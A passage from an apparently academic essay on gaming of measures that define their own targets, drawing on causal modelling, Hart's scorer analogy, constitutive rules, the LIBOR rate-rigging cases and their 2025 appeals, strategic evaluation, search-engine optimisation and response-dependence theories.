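The proof's arithmetic still holds despite this objection. I(f) measures what happens to the target when people change their features, so the only interventions are on X, and nobody has to set Y independently of it. The objection does affect the comparison of I(f) with a drug trial. For a constituted target, exposure to the rule causes people to change their features, but that change is itself a change in Y rather than a cause of one.

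Treating the defined variable as a cause can produce contradictory results. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes trials in which researchers assigned patients diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. The results depended on whether the diet raised LDL, which is harmful, or HDL, which is protective. Suppose that risk equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus other factors. Raising total cholesterol by one unit then adds 2 to the risk if the increase is in LDL, and subtracts 1 if it is in HDL. If LDL and HDL vary independently and equally, risk in patients' records will rise by an average of 0.5 per unit of total cholesterol, which is wrong for both diets. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that perhaps no causal graph is adequate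 for total cholesterol and heart disease, although the two are correlated.

A university that asks how a higher h-index affects its researchers' work has the same problem, because the answer depends on how the h-index went up.

Beckers and colleagues propose keeping defined variables in the model and adding their definitions as constraints, which rule out impossible combinations of values. Their first example includes temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, with heatstroke setting in at 40°C. If a causal equation sets the Celsius variable to 35 and someone sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 (40°C), no state of the model satisfies both the equation and the constraint. The person intervening must first disconnect the Celsius variable from its equation. The constraint then sets it to 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

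We could add points to a model of the league in the same way. To set City's points to 30, we would disconnect their results from their usual causes, and the constraint would then allow ten wins, nine wins and three draws, or any other results worth 30 points. Beckers and colleagues call such an intervention ambiguous. The constraint also rules out gaming in this kind of model, because the points can never differ from what the formula returns, so no team can have the score without the target.

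### Interventions that can't be surgical

Trying to change a defined variable on its own also shows what is unusual about it. The philosophers Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss this for biological mechanisms in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. When someone touches a mimosa, its leaves fold, and the folding consists of events in the plant's cells, including a release of potassium ions. The leaves can't fold without some such change in the cells. If the folding and the release aren't cause and effect, then whatever causes the folding must also directly cause a change in the cells. The touch is therefore a "fat-handed" intervention on the folding, not a surgical one, because it affects things along more than one causal path.

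Likewise, a coach can raise her team's points only by changing results. But the results can change without changing the points, because under the two-point rule a win and a defeat are worth the same as two draws.

Baumgartner and Gebharter use this to find out what constitutes what. If every cause of the whole that researchers find also changes one of its parts, the best explanation is that the parts constitute the whole. This conclusion could always be wrong, because the next experiment might find an exception. The rulebook makes the method unnecessary for football, but it could help with targets that have no rulebook. For example, a peerage might raise someone's social status without changing her income or education, in which case status is more than an index of the two.

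Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, argues that accounts based on fat-handedness fail, and looks instead for causal relations between the parts and particular stages of the whole. A season has such stages. City's coach may decide to attack in the spring because of the team's points at Christmas, and the spring results then make up part of the final total. So points can cause later results, even though they aren't an effect of the results they consist of.

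To test whether points help cause a team to win the title, we should let the team's results change along with its points. We then find that more points win titles. It may seem that City's results win the title and their points do nothing, because the points can't vary if we hold the results fixed. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this form rest on mistaken assumptions about what it is appropriate to hold fixed.

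### The objection from social categories

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more radical objection to causal diagrams in which sex or race is a separate node with arrows running to its supposed effects. They introduce it with an example about religion. Someone might draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility, or draw them the other way round. Either diagram treats being Catholic as something that exists apart from those practices and beliefs. By modularity, we could then switch every Catholic from Sunday Mass to a Saturday Shabbat service without changing what "Catholic" means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is absurd, because the practices help to make Catholicism what it is.

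Bynum and colleagues take their contrast between constitutive and causal relations from this paper. They show that if two features define each other, the arrows in the diagram would have to run both ways at the same instant, and there is no proper way to say which feature is the cause. Their method allows at most one such feature in a causal model.

If this objection carries over to constituted targets, the causal test doesn't apply to them, because "improvement" means an effect on the target and there is no such effect. The test would then fail by returning no verdict, rather than by classifying every successful response as an improvement.

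I(f) is not a purely causal quantity here, for the reason given above. But league points are a much simpler case than Catholicism, because the formula only goes from results to points. A 1–1 draw is the same event whether it earns one point or none, whereas going to Mass is not the same act for someone who has never heard of the Church. The objection is stronger for measures whose inputs change their meaning once people start counting them, as a friendly citation may when careers depend on citation counts.

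### Two models in place of one

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race and its constituents can't share a causal model, but they deny that this is a reason to give up causal modelling. They reject the assumption that everything must go into one model at one level of detail. They use two models and connect them with an alignment, a function that maps the values of the low-level variables to those of the high-level ones.

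Mossé and colleagues explain causal consistency with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. The low-level model has particular shades, and the high-level model has broad colours. The alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. We can repaint a crimson object cyan, see whether the bird pecks, and then translate into broad colours. Or we can translate first and then change red to blue in the high-level model. If both methods always give the same result, the alignment is causally consistent, and we can say without confusion that the colour red causes the pecking. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, but Mossé and colleagues regard this as harmless because modularity only has to hold within each model, not between them.

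The league fits this pattern well. A team's wins and draws determine whether it takes the title in the low-level model, and its points do in the high-level model. The formula 3 × wins + draws aligns the two. If City swap three draws for a win and two defeats, their points stay the same, and so do their chances of the title if only points count. If number of wins separates teams level on points, the swap might make City champions, and the alignment is then only approximately consistent, which Mossé and colleagues allow for. Total cholesterol fits the pattern much less well, because diets that raise it equally can have opposite effects on the heart.

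A target defined by its own measure can therefore be a legitimate causal variable, at least for decisions that depend only on the score. The statement "City's new tactics raised their points" also makes sense. It means that the tactics changed the results and that the formula gives the new results more points.

None of this restores a gap between score and target. An alignment is a function, so it gives each set of results exactly one value. When the score and the target are both that value, no change at the low level can change one without changing the other. The student who ran the script could do so only because there were two functions, one from her features to a forecast and another from her marks to an average. Putting those functions on a separate level makes the model tidier but doesn't change her situation.

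The framework can also handle rankings. Mossé and colleagues let an alignment depend on how features are distributed in a population, as the racial associations of a first name do. A student's class rank likewise depends on her classmates' marks as well as her own, but any given set of marks in the class gives her only one rank.

The framework requires people to state which alignment they are using. Mossé and colleagues stress that choosing one can involve moral judgment as well as evidence. In their imagined experiment, a male and a female actor go to job interviews with similar résumés, both wearing skirts and make-up. Whether this isolates the effect of gender depends on whether clothing is part of gender, which the experimenter can't determine from the model. A university that rewards "impact" also can't use the model to determine whether it has aligned impact with the right thing.

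### No gaming, or the wrong target?

One natural reaction to the collapse is to accept it. If a decision-maker really wants the score, then whoever raises it has given her what she wanted, and a complaint about gaming is only a complaint about how they raised it. The other natural reaction is to take the complaint as a sign that she never wanted the score for its own sake, and that somebody has written down the wrong Y.

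Accepting the result is clearly right for some targets. A supporter who wants City to win the league wants them to have the most points. If they get there with a string of dull 1–0 wins, she may wish they had played better football, but she doesn't think the title is fake. It would be odd to tell her that she really wanted something else.

It seems wrong for the software company. In the third row of the table, contributions rise by 1.25 and the applicants become worse engineers. If the company doesn't mind this, contributions were its target, but if it is dismayed, they weren't, regardless of its recruitment policy. The causal test can't distinguish these cases because the modeller chooses Y before the test begins. The modeller has to ask the company, or watch what it does when it finds out. A decision-maker with a constituted target should be indifferent between two ways of reaching the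 same score if everything else she cares about stays the same.

Each reaction can go too far. Always accepting the collapse of target into measure puts every measure beyond criticism, much as defining intelligence by a test makes that test automatically valid. But someone who always blames the label can turn any defeat into a case of gaming by inventing a suitable target afterwards. For example, if United lost the title to a cautious side, their supporters might claim that the league was always about attacking football, but this would be more convincing if they had said so before the season began.

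The two reactions are compatible. It can be true both that nobody gamed the contribution count and that the company should have been asking about skill.

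## Gaming by false inputs and broken procedure

An engineer who adds a hundred trivial lines to public projects has still made a hundred more contributions. If another engineer breaks into the database and enters a hundred contributions that nobody made, the company sees the same count. But even if the company wants only contributions, it would be odd to credit the intruder with an improvement.

The proof that nobody can game a constituted target doesn't cover the intruder, because it calculates a person's score from their features and assumes that the right features went into the formula. Real procedures have rules about these inputs, such as which results are official, who may vote and what a judge may consider. The error test set those rules aside by assuming that everyone followed the procedure. When someone doesn't, the result can be wrong by the procedure's own rules, even if there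 is nothing beyond the measure that it is supposed to track. We can call it procedural gaming when someone raises a constituted target by giving its procedure false inputs or breaking its rules.

### Final rulings that can be wrong

In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses a game to examine the saying that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He asks us to imagine players who apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree, then appoint a scorer whose rulings nobody may challenge. After that, a player's opinion of the score has no effect on the result, so in one sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. He may make an honest mistake, be drunk or deliberately ignore the rule, and record a run when the batsman never moved.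 The run counts because his ruling is final, but the ruling is still wrong.

Players accept this risk because they want disputes to end. They could let a higher official correct the scorer, but appeals have to stop with someone, and that person can also be careless or corrupt.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Even if he chose with some regularity, players who called out the score would only be predicting his ruling. A cricketer who says "that wasn't a run" is instead unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer, and he may be right when the scorer is wrong.

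If a captain bribes a cricket scorer to add twenty runs, the total is false, and anyone who watched the match can work out what it should have been. The same bribe can't falsify the total in scorer's discretion, because no total is the correct one. The scorer may have broken the law or a promise to the players, but he hasn't broken the scoring rule. Procedural gaming is possible only if the procedure could have required a different answer.

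Many verdicts require a good deal of judgment but aren't left to the scorer's discretion. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, sets out three senses of "discretion" that Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin distinguished. An official may have discretion because the decision takes judgment, because nobody can review it, or because the relevant authority has set no standard for it. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to use judgment, but he can still choose the wrong men, whereas an order to pick any five gives him no standard to get wrong. If an experienced soldier bribes the sergeant to let him stay at home, the sergeant misapplies the first order but not the second. Dworkin adds that even a free choice is subject to general standards of rationality and fairness, so we can criticise the sergeant for taking the bribe in either case.

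A game can also gradually turn into scorer's discretion. Hart thinks a few bad rulings leave a game of cricket intact, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players put up with it, they are no longer playing cricket. Similarly, if people routinely abuse any other procedure, there may eventually be no accepted rule left for them to break.

### Goals that shouldn't have counted

The philosophy of rules helps explain why breaking a rule can put a result itself in doubt. In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), John Rawls observed that some actions exist only within a practice. Without the game of baseball, people could still run across a field, but they couldn't steal a base. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle called the rules that create such actions constitutive, in contrast to regulative rules, such as table manners, which govern things people would do anyway. Constitutive rules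 often have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In a football match, for example, the ball crossing the line counts as a goal if the scoring side has committed no offence. Courts also depend on constitutive rules. Hart argues that without rules giving certain people authority to decide, nothing would distinguish a court's decision from a private person's.

Under Searle's formula, a cheat can fake X, as the intruder did with her contributions, or bring about X in the wrong context, for example by fielding an ineligible player. Citation rings and false votes on AI models exploit the same weaknesses in other procedures.

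In the quarter-final of the 1986 World Cup, Diego Maradona punched the ball into England's net. The referee missed the handball and gave the goal, and Argentina won 2–1. If goals are the target, the causal test counts this as an improvement of one goal, although under the rules no goal was scored. The score still stands because the referee's decision was final, though people still object to it.

Philosophers of sport disagree about whether a cheat can win. Bernard Suits argued that someone who breaks the rules isn't playing the game, and so can't win it. Craig Lehman objected that people don't treat cheats this way. Baseball fans widely believed that the pitcher Gaylord Perry threw illegal spitballs, but they still credited him with his wins. Suits's view seems too strong, since a single deliberate foul could leave a match without a winner. Hart's distinction avoids this problem. The win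 stands because the officials' rulings are final, but the other side can still object that a ruling was wrong.

### How banks fixed LIBOR

The London Inter-bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an interest rate that lenders and traders around the world wrote into their contracts. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), those contracts were worth well over $300 trillion. Every working day, for each currency and length of loan, each bank on a panel was asked at what rate it could borrow from other banks if it requested offers "in reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. and then accepted them. An agent ranked the answers, discarded the highest and lowest quarters, and published the average of the rest.

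LIBOR was therefore a constituted target. If every bank gave its genuine opinion and the agent did the arithmetic correctly, the published figure was LIBOR, even if all the banks had misjudged the market. But each bank was answering a question about something other than LIBOR, and could answer dishonestly.

Suppose eight banks submit 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06 and 2.07 per cent. The agent drops the two highest and two lowest, and the remaining four average 2.035 per cent. The bank that submitted 2.02 also has a swap, a contract in which one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays LIBOR. Both sides calculate interest on a notional sum that never changes hands, here one billion over three months. If the bank receives the LIBOR payments, it gains when the published rate rises. The table shows what it can achieve by changing its submission.

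| Submission | Four middle figures | Published rate | Gain on the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 2.02, 2.03, 2.04, 2.05 | 2.035 | 0 |
| 2.03 | 2.03, 2.03, 2.04, 2.05 | 2.0375 | 6,250 |
| 2.06 | 2.03, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06 | 2.045 | 25,000 |
| 2.50 | 2.03, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06 | 2.045 | 25,000 |

A submission of 2.06 raises the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. On one billion that is 100,000 a year, or 25,000 for three months, and the other side of the swap loses the same amount. Trimming limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. A submission of 2.50 raises the rate no more than 2.06 does, because the agent discards the 2.50 and another bank's 2.06 moves into the middle group in its place. If the bank at 2.03 joins in and both submit 2.50, the rate rises to 2.055 and the gain doubles.

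The published rate is T(s), where s is the submissions and T is the trimmed average. The procedure requires s to equal o, the submitters' genuine opinions. If our bank believes it could borrow at 2.02 but submits 2.06, then T(s) is 2.045 and T(o) is 2.035. The causal test can't detect this gap if the target is the published rate, because the published rate did go up. T(s) is LIBOR itself, the rate the swap pays out on, rather than a poor estimate of it like the university's forecast of a student's average.

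The sums in real cases could be smaller. In November 2005 a Deutsche Bank manager, Matthew Connolly, told the bank's submitter that his traders would prefer a higher one-month dollar rate, because they were due to receive payments on about $15 billion. The submitter had expected to enter 4.29 but entered 4.295. The other seven banks in the middle group had submitted 4.29, so the published rate was 4.29063. If the whole $15 billion depended on that day's rate, the change was worth roughly $7,800.

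Some banks also understated their borrowing costs in their submissions during the financial crisis, because a high figure would have suggested that they were in trouble. This "lowballing" was gaming in the ordinary causal sense, since a bank lowered a figure that others took as a sign of its health without becoming healthier. It didn't need to move the published average to do this.

### When is an opinion false?

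Tom Hayes traded contracts linked to yen LIBOR in Tokyo, first for UBS and then for Citigroup. In 2015 an English jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro. Neither man denied trying to influence submissions.

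Hayes's defence was that the LIBOR question usually had more than one good answer, because a bank might be able to borrow at several slightly different rates on a given morning. If a submitter thought two figures equally good, Hayes wanted the one that suited his trades. He accepted that asking for figures outside the range would have been wrong, but said he hadn't done so.

There is evidence that submitters had to make such choices. In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes how Deutsche Bank's main dollar submitter worked. He used a spreadsheet that drew on live market data, which he adjusted by hand, and consulted five brokers. When they disagreed, he sometimes followed the spreadsheet, sometimes a broker, and sometimes chose a figure in between.

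The judge at Hayes's trial effectively prevented the jury from considering this defence. He directed them that if a submitter took any account of trading advantage, the submission could not, as a matter of law, be a genuine assessment of the bank's borrowing rate, even if the submitter would have entered the same figure anyway.

In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that this was wrong and quashed both men's convictions. Lord Leggatt, who gave the judgment, reasoned that a borrowing rate of this kind is a matter of opinion. A bank that submits a figure implies that it is the submitter's opinion, so the submission is false only if the submitter doesn't hold that opinion. Whether he does is a question of fact for the jury. A trader's hope of profit may explain why a submitter would lie, but it doesn't prove that he did. If his honest estimate is 2.53 and he submits 2.53, it is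 hard to see what is false about the submission, even if he also considered the bank's profits.

The Court of Appeal had argued that only one answer could be right, because a bank with offers between 2.50 and 2.53 would take the cheapest and so could borrow at 2.50. Lord Leggatt agreed about that bank, but pointed out that submitters seldom had actual offers in front of them. They were estimating what a bank would have had to pay if it had asked. Someone who can only say that the answer lies between 2.50 and 2.53 has no reason to choose 2.50, which would be the best outcome for the bank but not the most likely one. So a figure isn't false as a matter of law just because the submitter chose it from a range.

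The court found ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man, so none of this means that the submissions were honest. A jury might infer from a trader's influence that the submitter didn't believe his own figure, but the judge couldn't tell them they had to.

The American court had used a more lenient test. A jury convicted Connolly and a colleague, Gavin Black, but in 2022 the appeal judges reversed their convictions and ordered acquittals. The judges held that a submission wasn't false if the bank could have requested, been offered and accepted a loan at that rate, whatever the motive. The submitter had testified that traders sometimes asked him for higher or lower figures than he would otherwise have entered. A jury applying the British test could treat this as evidence of lying, but the American judges found it insufficient because prosecutors hadn't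 shown that the bank couldn't have borrowed at those rates.

Lord Leggatt objected that the American test, taken literally, could never show that an inflated submission was false, because a bank can presumably always find someone to lend to it at more than the market rate. Our bank could borrow at 2.06, or at 2.50, if it was willing to overpay, so every row in the table would pass. Under the British test, 2.06 passes only if the submitter really thinks it is a fair answer. This seems the better account of a false input, since the LIBOR question was surely meant to find out what banks had to pay, not what they could be persuaded to pay. Hayes's lawyers didn't defend the American test in the Supreme Court.

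According to Newsday, the Serious Fraud Office decided that a retrial of Hayes and Palombo would not be in the public interest, so no properly directed jury will consider their cases. *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed* (Criminal Cases Review Commission, 2026) reports that the court overturned the convictions of five more men on 7 October 2026. The Commission had found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo. Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports his argument that he had entered the plea on the wrong legal basis. The court said it would give its reasons later.

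### Choosing within the range for profit

A submitter who thinks 2.02 and 2.03 are equally good answers, and enters 2.03 because it pays better, hasn't lied about his opinion, but he may still have broken the rules. The banks that set EURIBOR had agreed to a code of conduct, which the courts treated as a contract under Belgian law. The UK Supreme Court left in place the ruling that this code prohibited banks from considering their own profits. Under the code, submissions were supposed to reflect only how much banks were paying to borrow, which is unrelated to which answer would make money for a trader.

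Lord Leggatt compared the submitter to a teacher who believes any mark from 75 to 80 would be fair for a pupil's essay. The pupil's parents have promised the teacher money for a high mark, so she gives the essay 80. She can truthfully say she thinks 80 is a fair mark, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

Hart's account of discretion supports the comparison. Dajović's *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* discusses a 1956 lecture in which Hart described discretion as close to practical wisdom. Someone at a party who chooses a martini over a sherry because she likes martinis isn't exercising discretion, which requires a reason that others could rationally approve. The teacher has discretion over the mark because essays are hard to judge, but her fee isn't a reason that others could rationally approve.

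So procedural gaming can involve a lie or only a breach of the rules. The difference mattered in court because the prosecution had charged Palombo with conspiring to procure false or misleading submissions, and a breach of the code didn't by itself make a submission false. Lord Leggatt also doubted that prosecutors could have relied on the breach alone. Two people who agree to break a contract by not paying a debt, for example, haven't committed a crime.

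Not everyone accepted that choosing within the range was a breach. Nikolaus Bömcke, the main author of the EURIBOR code, said in a witness statement that if two rates were equally appropriate, a bank could submit either, including for commercial reasons. The working group he chaired had expected the views of 64 banks to balance out. This is plausible if the banks' interests differ, because the average may hardly move when one bank submits a slightly higher figure and another a slightly lower one. But the views won't balance out if most of the banks want a higher rate that day, or if they coordinate.

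The judge refused to use this evidence to interpret the code, because he found the text clear and Belgian law didn't require him to look further. The courts' reading is final, though Bömcke may still think it is wrong. His disagreement makes it harder to say how the procedure should have worked, since no one can identify a breach without first settling what the rule is. The formula doesn't help either, because if o is a range from 2.02 to 2.03, then T(o) is a range from 2.035 to 2.0375, and every rate in that range is consistent with an honest opinion.

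### Moving the rate honestly

Suppose the bank at 2.02 wants a higher LIBOR but won't lie to get it. Early in the morning it borrows so heavily that other banks become wary and raise their offers to 2.06. Its submitter, who knows nothing about the plan, honestly reports 2.06. If the bank borrows 100 million at 2.06 for three months and lends it at 2.02, it loses 10,000 on the lending but gains 25,000 on its swap.

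The submission is true and the agent's arithmetic is correct. Even by the causal test, there is no gaming if the target is the bank's borrowing cost, which did go up. But the plan looks like gaming, and it costs the other side of the swap exactly as much as the lie would have.

Criminal law often leaves gaps of this kind on purpose. Regulation Tomorrow's *Not Fair, But Not False* (2022) quotes the American judges' remark that the federal fraud statutes "are not catch-all laws". A procedure can have its own catch-all rule. The EURIBOR code required banks to refrain from anything that would damage EURIBOR, a rule that might well cover our bank's borrowing. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four badminton pairs who had tried to lose matches to get an easier draw, because the sport's code required players to use their best efforts. Rules like these make more conduct a breach, but they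 depend on someone judging what counts as damage or best efforts.

Without such a rule, the procedural account gives no grounds for objecting to the engineer with a hundred trivial contributions, or to Barbados in the 1994 Caribbean Cup. Barbados needed to beat Grenada by two goals to qualify, and were ahead 2–1 with a few minutes left. Under the tournament's rules, a drawn match went to extra time, where the first goal won the match and counted double. So Barbados deliberately scored an own goal to make it 2–2. Grenada then tried to score at either end, since losing 3–2 would also have put them through, and Barbados defended both goals. Barbados scored in extra time and qualified. Grenada's manager said he felt cheated, although he blamed the person who had written the rules.

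## Judging by a standard outside the measure

Grenada's manager couldn't point to a false score or a broken rule, but he still had grounds for complaint. He could appeal to the purpose of the measure, saying that a tournament exists to reward good football and that nobody had own goals in mind. Or he could appeal to what the organisers would have decided with better information, saying that they would have rejected the rule if they had seen where it led. Either appeal provides a standard outside the measure, by which even a target defined by its own measure can be judged.

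### What the test is for

Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, include the purpose of an evaluation in a formal model. Strategic classification usually has two players, which they call the subject and the evaluator. They add a third, society, which wants to find people with some property, such as competence in law, and leaves the testing to the evaluator.

In their model, a state is a full description of the subject, including what she can do and how she came to be able to do it. They define four sets of states:

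- I_s contains the states that have the property society is interested in.
- I_e contains the states that the evaluator wants.
- P contains the states that pass the test.
- R contains the states that the subject can reach with the effort she has to spend.

Any state is either in or out of each set, which makes sixteen combinations, or eight if we leave R aside. Laufer and colleagues illustrate all eight with a deliberately cartoonish law firm that wants recruits from affluent families. Because golf is traditionally a game for the well-off, the firm invites applicants to play a round during their interview visit. A student with a strong record who has never played before takes her law school's golf lessons, gets on well with a partner and is hired. She is in I_s because she will be a good lawyer, and in P because she passed. But she isn't in I_e, because the firm was using golf only as a sign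 of an affluent upbringing.

With only two players, she appears to have gamed the firm. Laufer and colleagues think her conduct may well be acceptable, because the lessons are a way to resist an unjust criterion. In *The right to game AI-systems*, Van den Boom (2026) goes further and proposes a right to game such systems in insurance, health and welfare as a way of contesting them.

Now suppose that all the firm wants is a recruit whose company the partner enjoyed on the course. "Fit" is then a constituted target, which the partner's verdict settles, and P equals I_e. Four of the eight combinations disappear, because the firm can no longer hire someone it doesn't want or reject someone it does. (Laufer and colleagues put such mismatches down to noise or error, unless a regulator has interfered with the test.) The student with the lessons is now exactly what the firm is looking for. These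 four combinations remain:

| Passes, and so suits the firm | Serves society | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Strong record, good company on the course |
| Yes | No | Weak record, good company on the course |
| No | Yes | Strong record, can't play |
| No | No | Weak record, can't play |

Nobody can game this firm, but in the second row the firm and the applicant both get what they want, and the public ends up with a poor lawyer. If we take legal competence as the target instead of the partner's verdict, we can apply the causal test again. A weak student who takes up golf raises her chances of a job without becoming better at law.

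Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in grade inflation. Students want high grades. Universities like to give them because they help graduates find jobs and keep alumni donating, and lecturers who mark generously get better teaching evaluations. If the university is happy with whatever grades its lecturers give, P equals I_e, and neither side has reason to complain about the other. But employers find it harder to tell graduates apart, and students may have less reason to work.

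Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 American colleges in which A grades rose from 15% of all letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students might have been doing better work, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the grades were too high. To call it inflation, we need a standard for A-grade work that doesn't change with the grades. In the model, I_s is that standard, and inflation means that I_e has grown relative to it.

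Here the evaluator is one of the parties doing the gaming, which the two-player model can't represent. Similarly, the hosts of an athletics meeting want world records, so they have a reason to lay the springiest track they can. The sport's governing body limits how springy a track may be, because one with enough spring would act like a trampoline. A record set on a track that exceeds the limit would suit both the runner and the hosts, but not the governing body.

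### Being qualified and becoming qualified

Even with I_s in place of the missing target, the three-party model and the causal test can still give different results, because the model classifies the state a person ends up in, while the test depends on whether her response changed the target.

The strong student would have been a good lawyer without golf lessons. The lessons improved her chances with the firm but not her competence, so by the causal test she gamed the interview, even with competence as the target. But Laufer and colleagues say that a good evaluation passes people if and only if they serve society's interests. By that standard, her lessons corrected a mistake, since the firm would otherwise have turned away a good lawyer.

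I think both descriptions are right, and gaming can remove an error as well as introduce one. The causal test is useful for predicting what a rule will encourage people to do. Filling a law school with golfers still doesn't make it better at law. The three-party model is more useful for deciding whether to object to a particular golfer.

### Search results and their purposes

A page's position in Google's results is whatever Google's ranking system returns, so position is a constituted target, although relevance to the person searching isn't. Weintraub (2011), in *J.C. Penney gets busted juicing its Google results*, reported that the American department store had bought and traded links to its site from unrelated websites, apparently through a search engine optimisation firm, the kind website owners hire to raise their position. The ranking system treated links as a sign of relevance, so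 the store rose in the results. When Google found out, it moved the store far down again.

Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises a 2019 study of search consultants in the United Kingdom in which the sociologist Malte Ziewitz used this case. Google publishes guidelines on good and bad optimisation, but the consultants often worked in between. Their clients paid them to respond to the ranking system, but going too far could bring a penalty for gaming it. They therefore had to keep judging how far they could go and showing that they stayed on the right side, which Ziewitz calls "ethical work". Kozlowska asks whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them isn't, and whether it matters that the site belongs to a struggling small business. A ranking formula that counts links can't be used to settle either question, because the links may be the same in every case.

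*Interrupting Platforms*, a more recent conference paper by Ziewitz, describes consultants as having helped both to maintain Google Search and to subvert it. A consultant who makes a slow, badly labelled site easy to read has presumably helped everyone.

Google decides which optimisation it penalises, but its purposes may not be the public's. Since 2024 it has acted against websites that publish other companies' content and use the site's good reputation to rank that content higher. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* presents this as protecting users from "deceptive pay-for-play tactics". But JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation and said the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate" way for publishers to earn money. News Media Europe, speaking for the publishers, replied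 that the policy exists to protect Google's own ranking systems. In terms of the three-party model, Google says that its I_e matches I_s, and the publishers deny it.

Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, from 30 August, penalties under the policy would affect searches made inside the European Economic Area differently from searches made outside it. Google can therefore treat the same newspaper page differently for a reader in Paris than for a reader in Toronto.

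Conflicting purposes can give the same act two labels, which is an obvious objection to judging by purpose, but the labels contradict each other only if we leave out the purposes. Hosting a partner's pages might be gaming if search results exist to show people the best page, but a fair use of a good name if search results should also help newspapers pay for journalism. Likewise, the engineer's extra contributions were gaming if the company wanted skill, but not if it wanted contributions. Which purpose should prevail is a political question that a definition of gaming can't be expected to settle. Some acts, though, are gaming under nearly any purpose. J.C. Penney's links, for example, seem to have served only J.C. Penney.

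Unstated purposes are harder to deal with. Laufer and colleagues point out that American colleges describe their admissions as "holistic review", which lets them avoid saying what aptitude for college is and leaves them room to favour the friends of trustees. An evaluator may also have several purposes. *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) defines gaming as an attempt to get a better outcome than the system's design intends. It then discusses Tinder Concierge, a coaching service that the dating app announced and later abandoned, which would have helped paying users get more matches. If the app sells this help, it presumably intends those customers to get a better outcome, so by this definition they may not be gaming it. They could still be gaming it relative to the purpose of matching people who will be happy together.

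The best evidence of a purpose is usually what the evaluator told people before they responded. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a law firm that selects for social class is unlikely to say so. But it is harder to tailor to a particular complaint than a purpose that someone supplies after losing.

### Approved because good, or good because approved?

When the measure is a verdict, such as the award of a prize, we can also ask whether the judges would have chosen the same person if they had known more, instead of asking what the prize is for. This might help because a quality can depend on people's judgments without being whatever they happen to say.

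In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but they disagree about why, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains. Socrates thinks the gods love an act because it is pious, which makes piety an independent target and the gods very good judges of it. Euthyphro thinks an act is pious because the gods love it, which makes piety a constituted target. Checking how often the gods are right wouldn't settle the disagreement, because on both views they always are.

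A novel wins a literary prize because the judges choose it, but they would probably say they chose it because it was good. Someone who doubts that there are facts about literary merit may suspect that only the first explanation is true.

A position between the two holds that colour depends on how things look to people, but that everyone looking at a thing can still be wrong about its colour. In 1989 the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts such as red. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives the rough formula that something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A tomato in a dark cellar is therefore red, although it doesn't look red to anyone. A white shirt doesn't become red when a red stage light makes it look red to the whole audience.

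Philosophers disagree about what makes the formula true. On Johnston's theory, redness is the disposition to look red. On the alternative Pettit favours, "red" may refer to an ordinary physical property of surfaces, and people's impressions only explain why the word refers to that property. Similarly, an essay's merit might be just a tendency to win the approval of well-informed readers, or it might be some feature of the writing that their approval helps us identify. A prize committee can use informed approval as its standard without deciding between these views.

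Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, argues that this analysis is wrong for many social concepts, because they depend on how people actually respond, not on how they would respond. Shells are money only while people accept them as money. He also imagines a game, much like Hart's game of "scorer's discretion", in which a referee's call changes the score even if the referee was bribed.

We can use his distinction to separate two claims about prizes. "Her essay won" depends on the verdict the judges gave, while "Her essay would have won if they had checked the sources" depends on a verdict they may never give. This second verdict can provide the missing standard.

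### Three entrants for an essay prize

An informed verdict is the verdict that the same judges would give under stated better conditions, such as more time or the relevant facts. Let V(x, c) be the mark that the judges give to essay x when they read it under conditions c. If c₀ stands for the actual conditions and c* for the better ones, then:

Y = V(x, c₀)

Y* = V(x, c*)

A response is gaming, in this sense, if it raises Y but not Y*. The causal test failed for verdicts because the score and the target were the same quantity. Here we have two quantities, and an entrant can change one of them without changing the other. Her gain divides into two parts:

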